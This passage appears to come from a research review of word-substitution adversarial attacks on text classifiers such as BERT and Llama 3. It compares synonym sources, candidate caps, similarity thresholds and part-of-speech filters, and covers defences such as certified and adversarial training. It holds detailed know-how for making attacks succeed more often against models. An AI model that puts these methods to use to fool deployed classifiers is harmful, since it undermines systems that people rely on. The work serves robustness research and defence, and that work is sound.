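In the results for the other search algorithms, the row for vectors with particle swarm search and the row for HowNet with genetic search contain the same six figures, so at least one of them is almost certainly a copying mistake. The comparisons that use neither row rank the sources in the same order as the table above. Against BERT on SST-2, genetic search succeeded 78.4% of the time with WordNet and 66.2% with the vectors, while particle swarm search succeeded 91.2% of the time with HowNet and 80.9% with WordNet.

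Yoo and colleagues found much larger gaps. Their greedy search tries every allowed swap at every position, makes the best one and repeats.

| Victim and dataset | Vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| BERT, MR | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.8% | 49.6% | 87.3% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 53.0% | 80.0% | 98.2% |
| LSTM, MR | 38.4% | 74.2% | 87.6% |

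Yoo and colleagues aimed to compare search algorithms, not sources, and they gave the sources different filters. A neighbour from the word vectors needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original word, a stricter limit than in the genetic attack or TextFooler. They exempted words from WordNet and HowNet because the vectors might lack some of these words, and because words from a curated knowledge base should be similar to the original anyway. The second reason is weak, since both sources often supply words with a different meaning, such as HowNet's "ham" for "pie".

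The sentence checks also differed. For vectors and HowNet, the changed text had to keep a BERTScore of at least 0.9, which compares two texts word by word using the vectors that BERT computes for each word in its context. For WordNet, the changed text had to keep a similarity of at least 0.9 as measured by a sentence encoder. Zhan and colleagues later found that a sentence encoder lowers success more than BERTScore does, so part of HowNet's lead over WordNet may come from the easier check. HowNet and the vectors had the same check, but the extra limit on the vectors still affects their comparison.

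### An equal cap puts vectors and masked models first

To measure the effect of the candidates, Zhan and colleagues attacked BERT on AG News, MR and SST-2 using six sources: counter-fitted vectors, WordNet, HowNet, and three masked language models (BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT). For each source, they varied the maximum number of candidates per word from 10 to 80 in steps of 10. They ran each setting twice on 500 randomly chosen texts and averaged the results.

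The experiments used two search algorithms, greedy search by word importance and a slower greedy search that tries every position. The AG News experiments used only the first, because the second took too long on that dataset's longer texts. This gives 240 combinations of source, cap, dataset and search algorithm.

They took the words with the highest cosine similarity from the vectors and the most probable words from the masked models. They sampled synonyms from WordNet and ranked HowNet's words by the similarity of their sememes. They define these basic candidate sets as unconstrained, so words from the vectors did not have to meet a distance limit, unlike those in the other two experiments.

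With the same cap, attacks using the masked models or the vectors succeeded considerably more often than those using WordNet or HowNet, but needed more queries. Attacks using RoBERTa needed fewer queries than those using the other masked models or the vectors, and succeeded about as often. Zhan and colleagues graph these results without giving the percentages, and they tested attacks only on BERT.

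Sources with the same cap can still supply different numbers of candidates. With a cap of 50, the vectors supply 50 words for anything in their vocabulary, and a masked model can always supply its 50 most probable words. By Zang and colleagues' count, WordNet supplies about three words on average and HowNet 11 to 14. Raising the cap made little difference to the results for WordNet and HowNet, and Zhan and colleagues suggest that these sources had no more words to supply. Their experiment therefore shows that attacks succeed more often with vectors and masked models when the attacker uses their long lists, but not that a typical word from those lists is more likely to fool BERT than a typical word from HowNet.

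### Does the number of candidates explain the rankings?

The number of candidates could explain why the rankings disagree. Under strict limits, HowNet supplies the most candidates and the vectors supply few. When the only limit is a high cap, the vectors supply more than HowNet.

The query counts in Yoo and colleagues' experiment support this explanation. Their greedy search tests every remaining one-word change before each swap, so it uses more queries when more candidates pass the filters. Against BERT on MR, a successful attack took an average of 35 queries with vectors, 69 with WordNet and 214 with HowNet. This order held for every victim model and dataset in their table, and it matched the order of the success rates.

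A search also uses more queries when it needs more swaps, but that cannot explain HowNet's high counts on Yelp. In the Yelp attacks that Yoo and colleagues checked for quality, greedy search changed 2.5% of the words with HowNet, 3.4% with vectors and 4.8% with WordNet. For a review of average length, 152 words, these percentages amount to about four, five and seven swaps. Dividing the average number of queries by the number of swaps gives a rough estimate of how many one-word changes survived the filters:

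| Source | Queries per success | Approximate swaps | Approximate surviving changes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 810 | 5.2 | 160 |
| WordNet | 1,480 | 7.2 | 200 |
| HowNet | 3,668 | 3.8 | 960 |

HowNet had roughly five or six times as many usable candidates as either of the others, which fits its lead.

Zang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by loosening the limits on the vectors. They took the 20 nearest neighbours instead of eight, raised the maximum distance from 0.5 to 1, and kept ten words after the language-model ranking instead of four. With genetic search against BERT on SST-2, this raised the success rate from 66.2% to 83.5%, above WordNet's 78.4% with the same search. With the looser limits, the vectors also beat WordNet in the other five combinations of victim model and dataset, though only by about a percentage point on IMDB. Which of the two sources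 did better therefore depended on the settings.

The longer lists raised the success rate on SST-2, but there is no sign that they produced more valid attacks. Human raters found the true label unchanged in 74.5% of the successful attacks with the strict limits and in only 56.5% with the loose ones. Multiplying these shares by the success rates gives an estimate that 49% of attacks with the strict limits fooled BERT and kept the true label, compared with 47% with the loose ones. The raters saw only 200 examples from each attack, so these estimates are too close to tell apart.

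The number of candidates does not fully explain the differences in success rate. On SST-2 and SNLI, the strictly filtered vectors gave slightly more candidates per word than WordNet, but WordNet's success rates with greedy search against BERT were 8.4 and 10.3 points higher. In the estimates for Yelp, WordNet and the vectors had similar numbers of surviving changes, but their success rates were 63.2% and 39.5%.

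WordNet attacks probably succeed more often because their candidates are often worse synonyms. The limits on the vectors leave only words close to the original, and a classifier is likely to treat many of these much like the original. WordNet attacks use synonyms from every sense of a word and often get the grammar wrong. Zang and colleagues show three attacks on a sentence about actors with so much charisma "that you'd be happy to listen to them reading the phone book". The vector attack replaced "happy" with "cheery", and the HowNet attack replaced it with "jovial". The WordNet attack changed "reading the phone book" to "take the phone book", evidently because "read" and "take" can both mean to study a subject. All three swaps fooled the classifier, but only the WordNet swap changed the sentence's meaning and broke its grammar.

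The average number of candidates per word can also hide large differences between words. A source with nine candidates for every third word and none for the rest has the same average as a source with three for every word. The first source will do better if its candidates cover the words the classifier relies on.

### How the search algorithm affects the ranking

HowNet's lead over WordNet can disappear when the attacker changes only the search algorithm. Yoo and colleagues found this when they attacked BERT on MR:

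| Search algorithm | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, trying every position | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| Greedy, in the order PWWS uses | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Greedy, most important word first (by deletion) | 54.0% | 53.6% |
| Greedy, words in random order | 53.4% | 48.8% |

Ranking words by deletion shows which words matter to the classifier, but not whether they have damaging replacements. PWWS considers both, and using its order raised HowNet's success rate by 20 points but WordNet's by only four. One possible reason is that, in a short review, a few weak swaps of important words use up most of the change that the sentence check allows, leaving too little room for a better swap later. Yoo and colleagues did not test this. On Yelp and SNLI, HowNet's success rate stayed well above WordNet's with every search algorithm.

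Comparisons between complete attacks are poor evidence about synonym sources, because each attack also has its own search algorithm. *Adaptive Immune-based Sound-Shape Code Substitution for Adversarial Chinese Text Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several attacks on five Chinese datasets. Average success was 89.9% for the PSO attack (which uses HowNet), 74.6% for the genetic attack (which uses vectors) and 69.1% for BERT-Attack. The search algorithm alone could account for the 15-point gap between the PSO and genetic attacks. In Zang and colleagues' experiment, switching from greedy to particle swarm search with the same HowNet candidates produced a slightly larger gain, raising success against BERT on SST-2 from 74.8% to 91.2%.

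### A controlled comparison on Chinese text

Liu, Cai and Qi (2023), in *Expanding Scope*, compared HowNet with a masked language model on Chinese text, using the same importance-ranked greedy search for both. From HowNet, they took the five words with the most similar sememes for each word. Their masked model was XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that can predict Chinese words of more than one character. They ran each attack on 500 texts from each dataset, with and without requiring a sentence similarity of at least 0.9.

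| Victim and dataset | Sentence check | HowNet | Masked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, shopping reviews | No | 81.2% | 53.7% |
| BERT, shopping reviews | Yes | 56.5% | 48.0% |
| RoBERTa, Chinanews | No | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| RoBERTa, Chinanews | Yes | 75.0% | 75.8% |

HowNet's lead on the reviews fell from 28 points to eight when the sentence check was applied, so much of that lead came from swaps that changed the sentence too much to pass. HowNet supplied at most five words at a time, so the lead did not depend on a very long list.

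On Chinanews, a collection of news items sorted by topic, the two sources had nearly equal success rates. A half-point difference there is about two texts. The victim model changed along with the dataset, so either change could explain why HowNet's lead disappeared.

Four volunteers rated 30 examples from each attack on the reviews, all of which had passed the sentence check. On a scale of one to five, HowNet's examples scored 2.9 for keeping the original label and 2.7 for fluency, the lowest scores of the five attacks in the study. The masked model's examples scored 3.4 and 3.7. Liu and colleagues explain that the victim models can handle common synonyms, so an attack often succeeds only with a distant or unusual one. That explanation would also fit WordNet's lead over the strictly filtered vectors in English.

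The examples include bad swaps from both sources. In a news item about the death of a Japanese animation director, the HowNet attack replaced "director" with a word for the lead player in an orchestra, and the classifier changed its topic label from entertainment to culture. In a hotel review, the masked model changed a complaint that there was no Wi-Fi into "use Wi-Fi". After this and one other swap, the classifier labelled the review positive.

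Liu and colleagues also combined HowNet and the masked model with two sources specific to Chinese, which replace characters with others that sound or look similar. With the sentence check, the combined attack succeeded on 87.5% of the reviews, while no single source exceeded 56.5%. The sources evidently worked on different texts, or on different words in the same text, so even a low-ranked source can add many successes.

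### Newer victim models

Recent studies attack newer models but rarely compare synonym sources. *MSCR* (2025) tests whether large language models still solve maths problems after an attacker replaces one word in the question. It pools up to ten neighbours from the model's own word vectors, five WordNet synonyms, and any word to which BERT gives a probability above 0.1. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell by 19 to 50 points across 12 open models. Because the candidates were pooled, these results do not show which source contributed most, and solving a maths problem is a different task from classifying a text.

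*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) also attacks large language models, using counter-fitted vectors. It argues that these vectors already restrict the substitutes to words with suitable meanings. This is doubtful, because Chiang and Lee found that over 90% of the neighbours they examined were not synonyms in any sense WordNet lists.

The closest to a comparison of sources comes from Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert (2025), in *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms*. They attacked several classifiers with WordNet synonyms, including ones based on DeBERTa, a successor to BERT, and Llama 3, a large language model from 2024. With greedy search, the success rates were:

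| Victim | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 99% | 73% |
| DeBERTa | 70% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 98% | 67% |

Llama 3 was hardly more robust than DistilBERT, a much smaller and older model. But Belde and colleagues set no limit on the number of words changed, and their successful attacks on Llama 3 changed an average of 28% of the words in AG News texts. Zang and colleagues set a limit of 25%.

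Belde and colleagues also replaced WordNet with a method that hides each word and takes BERT's suggestions, but found no significant improvement in success rate or number of queries. This seems to conflict with Zhan and colleagues' finding that masked models beat WordNet. However, Belde and colleagues ran several of their other tests of single settings on IMDB against DistilBERT, where WordNet already succeeds at least 98% of the time. If they used the same dataset and model for this test, BERT's suggestions could not have done noticeably better. A test on AG News against Llama 3 would be more informative, because WordNet fails there on about a third of the texts that the model classifies correctly.

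## How do the number of neighbours and the similarity threshold change success?

An attacker who uses word vectors or a language model can make the candidate lists almost any length by changing two settings. The neighbourhood size, $k$, is the largest number of candidates per word, and the similarity threshold is how close a candidate must be to the original. A larger $k$ or a looser threshold usually raises the success rate, but it also requires more queries and lets in more words that are not synonyms.

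### The settings of well-known attacks

The published values of $k$ range from 5 to 50, and two attacks set no limit. Most of the table comes from an appendix by Zhan and colleagues. TextBugger also misspells words, A2T is a fast attack designed for training more robust classifiers, and the improved genetic attack is a 2019 revision of the genetic attack.

| Attack | Source | Largest number of candidates ($k$) | Limit on word similarity |
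|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Vectors | 5 | None |
| Genetic attack | Vectors | 8 | Euclidean distance at most 0.5 |
| A2T | Vectors or BERT | 20 | Cosine at least 0.8 |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 48 | None |
| BAE | BERT | 50 | None |
| CLARE | RoBERTa | 50 in TextAttack, no cap in the paper | None |
| Improved genetic attack | Vectors | 50 | 0.5 (measure unclear) |
| TextFooler | Vectors | 50 | Cosine at least 0.7 in the paper, 0.5 in TextAttack |
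| PWWS | WordNet | No cap | None |
| PSO attack | HowNet | No cap | None |

Zhan and colleagues list 0.5 as a minimum similarity for both genetic attacks. This is a mistake for the original attack, whose paper gives 0.5 as the maximum distance. They may have made the same mistake with the improved version.

TextAttack's version of TextFooler has a looser similarity threshold than the paper's, so anyone who runs the attack through the library uses the looser one, even if they cite the paper for the stricter one.

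People who build their own attacks may use yet another number of neighbours, because TextAttack takes only 15 from the vectors by default.

### How the two settings interact

The tighter of the two limits decides how many candidates an attack gets. If $n(\theta)$ words have a similarity of at least $\theta$ to the original, the number of candidates before any other filter is

$$\min\big(k,\; n(\theta)\big)$$

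Suppose a word has 12 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and 90 with at least 0.5. With $k = 8$, the attack gets eight candidates at either threshold. With $k = 50$, it gets 12 at the stricter threshold and 50 at the looser one. Varying only $k$ at a threshold of 0.7 would therefore suggest that $k$ hardly matters, and varying only the threshold with $k = 8$ would suggest that the threshold doesn't matter at all.

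### Why longer lists bring diminishing returns

A toy calculation shows how much $k$ could matter. Assume that each candidate has a 2% chance of flipping the classifier's answer, independently of all the others. The chance that at least one of $k$ candidates works is then

$$1 - 0.98^k$$

If the attacker can try $k$ candidates for each of ten words, the exponent becomes $10k$.

| $k$ | One word to attack | Ten words to attack |
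|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 64% |
| 8 | 15% | 80% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 20 | 33% | 98% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% |

When there is only one word to attack, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 50 raises the success rate from 15% to 64%. With ten words, most attacks already succeed with short lists, so longer lists help less.

Real candidates are not independent. If substituting "film" doesn't change the model's answer, "movie" probably won't either. Real attacks also combine several swaps that would each fail alone. So the percentages are not predictions, but $k$ should still matter most when a text has few words worth attacking.

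### What happened when experimenters changed *k*

In their comparison of sources, Zhan and colleagues raised the cap on candidates from 10 to 50 on AG News and left the rest of the attack unchanged. Success rose by 19% and the number of queries by 121%.

These are evidently relative changes, not percentage points. Zhan and colleagues don't say so, but elsewhere in the paper they report a rise in average success from 52.34% to 82.04% as an increase of 56.74%, which is correct only as a relative change. An increase of 19% would therefore raise a 60% success rate to about 71%, not 79%.

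Each successful attack therefore took about 1.9 times as many queries (2.21 divided by 1.19). Zhan and colleagues conclude that attackers should not simply choose a large $k$. They propose two standard settings, one for attacks that are hard to notice and one for attacks that succeed often, and both use a cap of 20.

The cap increased fivefold, but the number of queries rose much less. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries for any $k$, and the attack with longer lists changed 15% fewer words. The figures may also be averages over all six sources, which would hide larger changes for the vectors and masked language models, because results for WordNet and HowNet hardly changed with the cap.

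Zhan and colleagues found that, by automatic measures, a larger neighbourhood raised sentence similarity by 0.94% and cut the number of added grammatical errors by 5.3%. Jin and colleagues had warned that it would make the changed text less similar to the original. The similarity score probably rose because an attacker with more candidates finds a damaging one sooner and so changes less of the text, which can happen even if the replacements are worse.

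The 42 extra words an attacker gets by going from 8 neighbours to 50 are probably worse on average. Chiang and Lee found only 0.22 matched-sense synonyms among 30 neighbours from the vectors. At that rate, the 42 words would include about 0.3 such synonyms, and the rate presumably falls further down the list. Most of the 42 would be unsuitable even by a looser standard than WordNet's.

### Cutting off unlikely candidates

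Li and colleagues tested their BERT-Attack and found that it succeeded more often as they took more of BERT's proposals for each word. They also tried dropping proposals to which BERT gave a low probability, which reduced the number of queries.

*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (2024) repeated this comparison on IMDB. With a cut-off, BERT-Attack needed noticeably fewer queries, and the classifier's accuracy under attack was only slightly higher. The paper concludes that some words on the full list were useless to the attacker, which supports using a probability threshold like CLARE's.

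### Raising the word-similarity threshold

Zhan and colleagues also tested the similarity threshold, with the cap fixed at 30 candidates. They required a minimum cosine similarity between the counter-fitted vectors of each candidate and the original word, and tried six minimums from 0.5 to 0.95. The attacks succeeded less often with a threshold than without one.

A less predictable result was that the threshold always increased the number of grammatical errors. In the attacks on MR and SST-2 that tried every position, it could also make the changed text less fluent, increase the number of swaps and make the whole sentence less similar to the original.

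Zhan and colleagues don't explain the extra errors. One possible reason is that a word's closest neighbours often include other forms of the same word, such as "defines" for "define". These easily pass a similarity test but break the grammar. A strict threshold may also remove the single swap that would have changed the classifier's prediction, so the attack needs several weaker ones. Zhan and colleagues leave the word threshold out of both their standard settings.

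### What human raters made of looser limits

Automatic scores can't show whether a changed text's original label is still correct. Zang and colleagues asked people about this in the experiment described earlier, which gave the genetic attack more neighbours and looser limits. For vectors of length one, the new maximum distance of 1 corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.5, the same limit as in TextAttack's TextFooler.

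| Victim and dataset | Success with strict limits | Success with loose limits |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| BERT, SST-2 | 66.2% | 83.5% |
| BERT, SNLI | 44.3% | 62.9% |
| LSTM, IMDB | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| LSTM, SST-2 | 67.7% | 90.3% |
| LSTM, SNLI | 44.4% | 58.0% |

The gains were smallest on IMDB, whose long reviews offer many words to attack. The toy calculation shows the same pattern, although success on IMDB was already so high that it had little room to rise.

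On SST-2, the share of successful attacks on BERT that kept their true label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. The raters chose between positive and negative, so 56.5% is close to the result expected if the swaps had removed all of the original sentiment and the raters were guessing, which is about 50%. For unchanged sentences, the raters' label matched the dataset's 90% of the time.

With 200 examples in each group, an 18-point fall is too large to attribute to chance. For attacks on the LSTM, the share fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%, which could be due to chance.

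The looser limits did not increase the estimated share of attacks on BERT that both succeeded and kept the true label. For the LSTM, that share rose by 10 points, from 44% to 54%, while the reported success rate rose by 23 points. Zang and colleagues changed the number of neighbours, the distance limit and the language-model ranking all at once, so their results don't show which change did the most harm.

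### How defenders use candidate sets

Researchers who train classifiers to ignore synonym swaps also have to choose a candidate set, and many have chosen short lists like the genetic attack's.

Jia and colleagues trained classifiers with a certified defence, one that can prove that no combination of permitted swaps will change the answer for a given text. Checking every combination is impossible, so they use a method called interval bound propagation. For each word in the text, it takes the vectors of all permitted replacements and finds the smallest and largest value of each entry:

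$$\ell_{ij} = \min_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{ij} = \max_{w \in S(x,i)} \phi(w)_j$$

Here $S(x,i)$ is the set of words allowed at position $i$, including the original, and $\phi(w)_j$ is entry $j$ of the vector for $w$. These ranges form a box that contains the vector of every permitted word. The method then uses the ranges to calculate lower and upper bounds on each later value in the network. If the worst possible final score still gives the right answer, no permitted swap can make the model answer wrongly.

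In the following invented example, the text is one word, "film", and each vector has two entries, $a$ and $b$. The classifier calculates $2a - b$ and changes its answer if the result exceeds 1.

| Word | $a$ | $b$ | $2a - b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| movie | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| picture | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| photo | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the set contains only "film", "movie" and "picture", $a$ is at most 0.6 and $b$ is at least 0.4. The result can't exceed 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, which proves that the text is safe. Adding "photo" raises the largest $a$ to 0.9 and the limit to 1.4, so the proof fails. This happens because the method has to allow for $a = 0.9$ with $b = 0.4$, a combination that no word in the set has. Substituting "photo" gives a result of only 0.9, which would not change the answer.

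A single distant candidate can therefore prevent the defender from proving robustness, even if that word would not fool the classifier. Jia and colleagues reduce the problem by training the classifier to keep the worst-case loss small and to arrange the word vectors so that the boxes fit tightly. They allow each word at most eight counter-fitted neighbours, which must fall within a distance limit and pass a language-model check.

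On IMDB, the certified classifiers kept 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% after normal training and 35% after training on extra texts with swapped words. On SNLI, they also kept 75%, compared with 41% after normal training and 71% after training on the extra texts.

This guarantee covers only the words in the sets. TextFooler starts with 50 candidates per word, so at least 42 of them must lie outside a set of eight, whichever vectors the attacker uses. The part-of-speech and sentence filters may remove many of the 42, but the guarantee doesn't cover any that remain.

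### The cost of larger sets

A defender could include more words in each synonym set, but a classifier that treats more words alike has less information for telling texts apart. Even with small sets, certified training lowers accuracy on unchanged text. *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Wang and He, 2022) reports that a simple neural network trained on IMDB with Jia and colleagues' method was 81.7% accurate on unchanged reviews, compared with 89.7% after normal training.

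*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) describes a more severe case in SAFER, another certified defence. SAFER's word sets form a network that links many unrelated words. SAFER gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unchanged text fell from 96% to 82%. Words with several meanings can create such links. For example, "film" leads to "picture" and "picture" to "photo", which links "film" to "photo" even though they mean different things.

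Large classifiers are also harder to certify, because the ranges in interval bound propagation widen with each layer of the network. By the end of BERT, they are too wide to prove anything. The 2022 paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB texts and 90.58% of Yelp texts, but these certificates, like any others, cover only a stated set of swaps.

### Testing a defence on its own word list

A defence looks strongest when the attacker has to use the defender's synonym list. Yang and colleagues' defence pulls the vectors of listed synonyms together during training and pushes other words apart. Their list contains up to eight counter-fitted neighbours per word within a distance of 0.5, and they use it for both attacks and defences in all their experiments. "PWWS" and "PSO" in their results therefore evidently refer to search algorithms, not to attacks that take words from WordNet and HowNet.

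For BERT on IMDB, the accuracies were:

| Training | No attack | PWWS search | Genetic search | PSO search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.4% | 16.6% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Yang and colleagues' defence | 91.3% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 80.0% |

With the PWWS search, the success rate falls from about 82% to 11%. All three searches do about equally badly against the defended model, which suggests that few combinations of words from the list can still fool it. The results don't show how the model would respond to words outside the list.

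The length of the list also affects comparisons between defences. Yang and colleagues tested SEM, an earlier defence that replaces all the words in a group of synonyms with the same code before the text reaches the classifier. SEM's developers had used four neighbours per word. Yang and colleagues used eight and found lower accuracy under attack than SEM's developers had reported, a difference they attribute to the more aggressive setting.

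### What happens when the attacker changes source

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked robustly trained classifiers with words from inside and outside the defender's synonym list. They trained three kinds of model on SST-2 with Jia and colleagues' method, and a small transformer (the type of network BERT uses) with a related method. All four defences used Jia and colleagues' synonym sets. The genetic attack took its words from the same counter-fitted synonyms, while BAE took its words from BERT.

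| Victim | Genetic attack, normal training | Genetic attack, robust training | BAE, normal training | BAE, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 57.0% | 28.0% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| Convolutional network | 62.0% | 23.0% | 71.0% | 64.4% |
| LSTM | 60.0% | 24.0% | 68.3% | 61.0% |
| Small transformer | 73.0% | 56.0% | 74.3% | 71.6% |

(A bag-of-words model ignores word order, and a convolutional network looks at short runs of neighbouring words.)

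Robust training cut the genetic attack's success rate by 17 to 39 percentage points, but BAE's by only 3 to 7. The two attacks use different search algorithms, so their success rates aren't directly comparable, but this matters much less when comparing how far each rate fell. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BAE's rate fell less because BAE can use words outside the counter-fitted synonyms. They tested the genetic attack on only 100 texts and BAE on 872, but the difference between the two falls is too large for the smaller sample to explain.

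The genetic attack still succeeded on some texts because certified training makes proofs possible for more texts, but not for all of them.

Some of BAE's successes do not show a weakness in the defence. One negative review said that a film "resembles a bad high school production of grease". BAE changed "bad" to "great", and the robust bag-of-words model correctly changed its answer to positive. The genetic attack's version, "a naughty high school production of lubrication", was little better. A defender has no reason to make a classifier treat "bad" and "great" alike, so a fair test needs good substitutes that are not on the defender's list.

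Zhang and colleagues also found a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the list. They changed a few words of a test sentence to make a new, natural sentence that could differ in meaning, then swapped one word for a synonym from the defender's own list. In the same review, they replaced "grease" with "musicals". The robust model rated the new sentence negative with 60% confidence, but swapping "bad" for "unhealthy" changed the rating to positive with 67% confidence.

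For the robust convolutional network, they found such a sentence near 96% of the test examples, after changing 1.3 words on average. A proof for one sentence therefore doesn't extend to similar sentences, even for swaps on the list. However, "unhealthy" is a doubtful synonym for "bad" here. Human raters found that the synonym swap kept the sentiment in only 71% of the new sentences, compared with 85% of the originals.

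### Training on one source and attacking with another

A simpler defence is adversarial training, which adds successful adversarial examples to the training data. Zang and colleagues made 692 examples with each of three attacks, a tenth the size of the SST-2 training set, and retrained an LSTM with each batch added. The table shows the resulting change in each attack's success rate, in percentage points.

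| Source of the training examples | Genetic attack (vectors) | Greedy attack (WordNet) | PSO attack (HowNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | −2.60 | −2.67 | −1.07 |
| WordNet | −0.60 | −3.50 | +0.03 |
| HowNet | −3.53 | −3.13 | −2.93 |
| HowNet, valid examples only | −5.10 | −3.53 | −4.33 |

Training on the WordNet examples helped against the WordNet attack but made no difference to the HowNet attack, which still succeeded almost 94% of the time. Training on the HowNet examples helped a little against all three attacks, possibly because HowNet's longer lists include more of the words from the other sources. The search algorithms also differed. Most of the changes are small enough that retraining the same model could produce different figures.

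For the last row, Zang and colleagues hand-picked 692 HowNet examples that kept their true label. The LSTM learned more from these than from the unselected examples, perhaps because training on an example whose true label has changed leads it to give the wrong answer. If they had trained on examples from the loosened vector attack, many of the training labels would have been wrong, because raters chose the original label for those examples only slightly more often than chance.

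## What do part-of-speech filters and stop-word lists do to success?

Attackers use two rules to keep changed texts grammatical. A part-of-speech filter removes candidates of a different word class from the original, such as a verb proposed in place of a noun. A stop-word list names common words, such as "the" and "not", that the attack must leave unchanged. Zhan and colleagues tested both rules and found that each generally lowered the success rate. Stop-word lists improved the changed texts by most measures, but the part-of-speech filter added grammatical errors.

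### How the part-of-speech filter works

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word in a text as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. It uses the surrounding sentence because many English words belong to more than one class. "Show" is a noun in "I enjoyed the show" and a verb in "They show promise". The attack tags the original word and each candidate, and keeps only the candidates whose tags match the original's.

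Which substitutes pass a part-of-speech filter depends on how detailed its tags are. Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* describes a coarse scheme that marks only the core categories and leaves finer grammatical properties to separate labels. More detailed schemes for English have different tags for singular and plural nouns, and for verb forms such as "show", "showed" and "showing".

Suppose an attacker wants to replace "show" in "I enjoyed the show", and the tagger labels five invented candidates as follows. The last column shows the results under a looser rule that also lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

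| Candidate | Tag | Fine tags | Coarse tags | Coarse tags, noun–verb swaps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| programme | Singular noun | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| performances | Plural noun | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| staging | Verb, "-ing" form | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| demonstrate | Verb, base form | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| theatrical | Adjective | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The strictest filter leaves one candidate and the loosest leaves four. The strictest filter removes two good candidates, since "I enjoyed the performances" and "I enjoyed the staging" are both fine. The loosest filter keeps both but also allows the ungrammatical "I enjoyed the demonstrate".

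Coarse part-of-speech tags can let through a substitute whose ending doesn't fit the rest of the sentence. In examples from Jin and colleagues, TextFooler changed "faces are very expressive" to "face are very affective" and "The boys are in band uniforms" to "The boys are in band garment". A filter that distinguished singular from plural nouns would have removed "face" and "garment".

### TextFooler's exception for nouns and verbs

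According to the TextFooler paper, the attack keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. The released code also allows nouns and verbs to replace each other.

TextFooler's part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which the paper does not mention. When a user asked about this on GitHub, a developer replied that there had been no time during the experiments to design a finer rule. A strict rule would have rejected some good candidates, such as the "-ing" form of a verb in place of a noun. TextFooler's published success rates therefore probably include swaps between nouns and verbs.

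TextAttack copied the exception into its version of TextFooler and made it the default in its general part-of-speech filter, so new attacks that use the filter get the looser rule unless the user switches it off.

### Tagging a candidate alone or in its sentence

TextAttack puts each candidate in the original word's place and tags it together with up to four words before it and three after. This context helps the tagger classify ambiguous words such as "display". By default, the neighbouring words come from the original text, so earlier swaps do not affect the tags.

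The tagger can also make mistakes because it uses context, and may give a badly fitting word the tag that is usual in that position. This could explain why TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "diction" when Jin and colleagues switched off only the sentence-similarity check. The part-of-speech filter should have rejected a noun in place of an adjective, but the tagger may have tagged "diction" as an adjective because it followed "very".

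TextAttack's code can also give the wrong tag to a word that occurs twice close together, because it uses the tag of the first match it finds in the surrounding words. In "They love a love story", the second "love" is a noun, but the code would tag it as a verb, like the first. A strict filter would then reject the noun "romance" as a replacement. The noun–verb exception hides this error by accepting "romance" anyway.

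Some attacks don't tag the candidates, because WordNet and HowNet already record each sense's part of speech. OpenAttack relies on this for WordNet. A comment in its code mentions a check that the synonym has the same part of speech, but the line beside it checks only whether the synonym is the same word as the original. A part-of-speech check would have caught some of the words the code creates by shortening phrases, such as the adjective "domestic" as a replacement for "dog".

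### Different taggers

Jin and colleagues say their part-of-speech tagger comes from spaCy, a language-processing library. TextAttack uses NLTK's tagger by default and also offers Flair's and Stanza's. Yoo and colleagues used Flair's tagger in their comparison of search algorithms and applied the part-of-speech filter to all three of their synonym sources.

Taggers can disagree about a word, and they also use different coarse tags. NLTK's coarse scheme counts names as nouns and auxiliary verbs as verbs, while Universal Dependencies gives each group its own tag. With NLTK's tags, an attack could replace the company name "Apple" with an ordinary noun such as "fruit". A filter using Universal Dependencies tags would reject the swap if the tagger recognised "Apple" as a name and "fruit" as a noun. This difference matters most for news stories, which contain many names.

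A paper that reports only "we required the same part of speech" leaves out several choices that affect the size of the candidate set.

### What happened when the filter was switched on

Zhan and colleagues attacked BERT with and without the part-of-speech filter, using the same six sources and three datasets as their other tests. They plot the results but don't give the numbers, so only the direction of each change is clear.

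| Measure | Effect of the part-of-speech filter |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Lower |
| Increase in perplexity, as measured by GPT-2 | Smaller |
| Added grammatical errors | More, in every test |
| Words changed | Slightly more, in most tests |
| Sentence similarity | Slightly lower, in most tests |

Lower success is expected, since the filter only removes candidates. The smaller rise in perplexity also makes sense, because a noun in a noun's place is easier for a language model to predict than a verb. Surprisingly, the filter led to more errors, even though it was intended to protect grammar.

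One possible reason is the same as for a strict similarity threshold: the attack loses its most damaging swaps and has to make more of the weaker ones, each of which may break the grammar. Zhan and colleagues do not test this explanation, and simple arithmetic shows that it needs help. If an attack makes $n$ swaps and each adds an average of $e$ errors, the total is

$$\text{added errors} = n \times e$$

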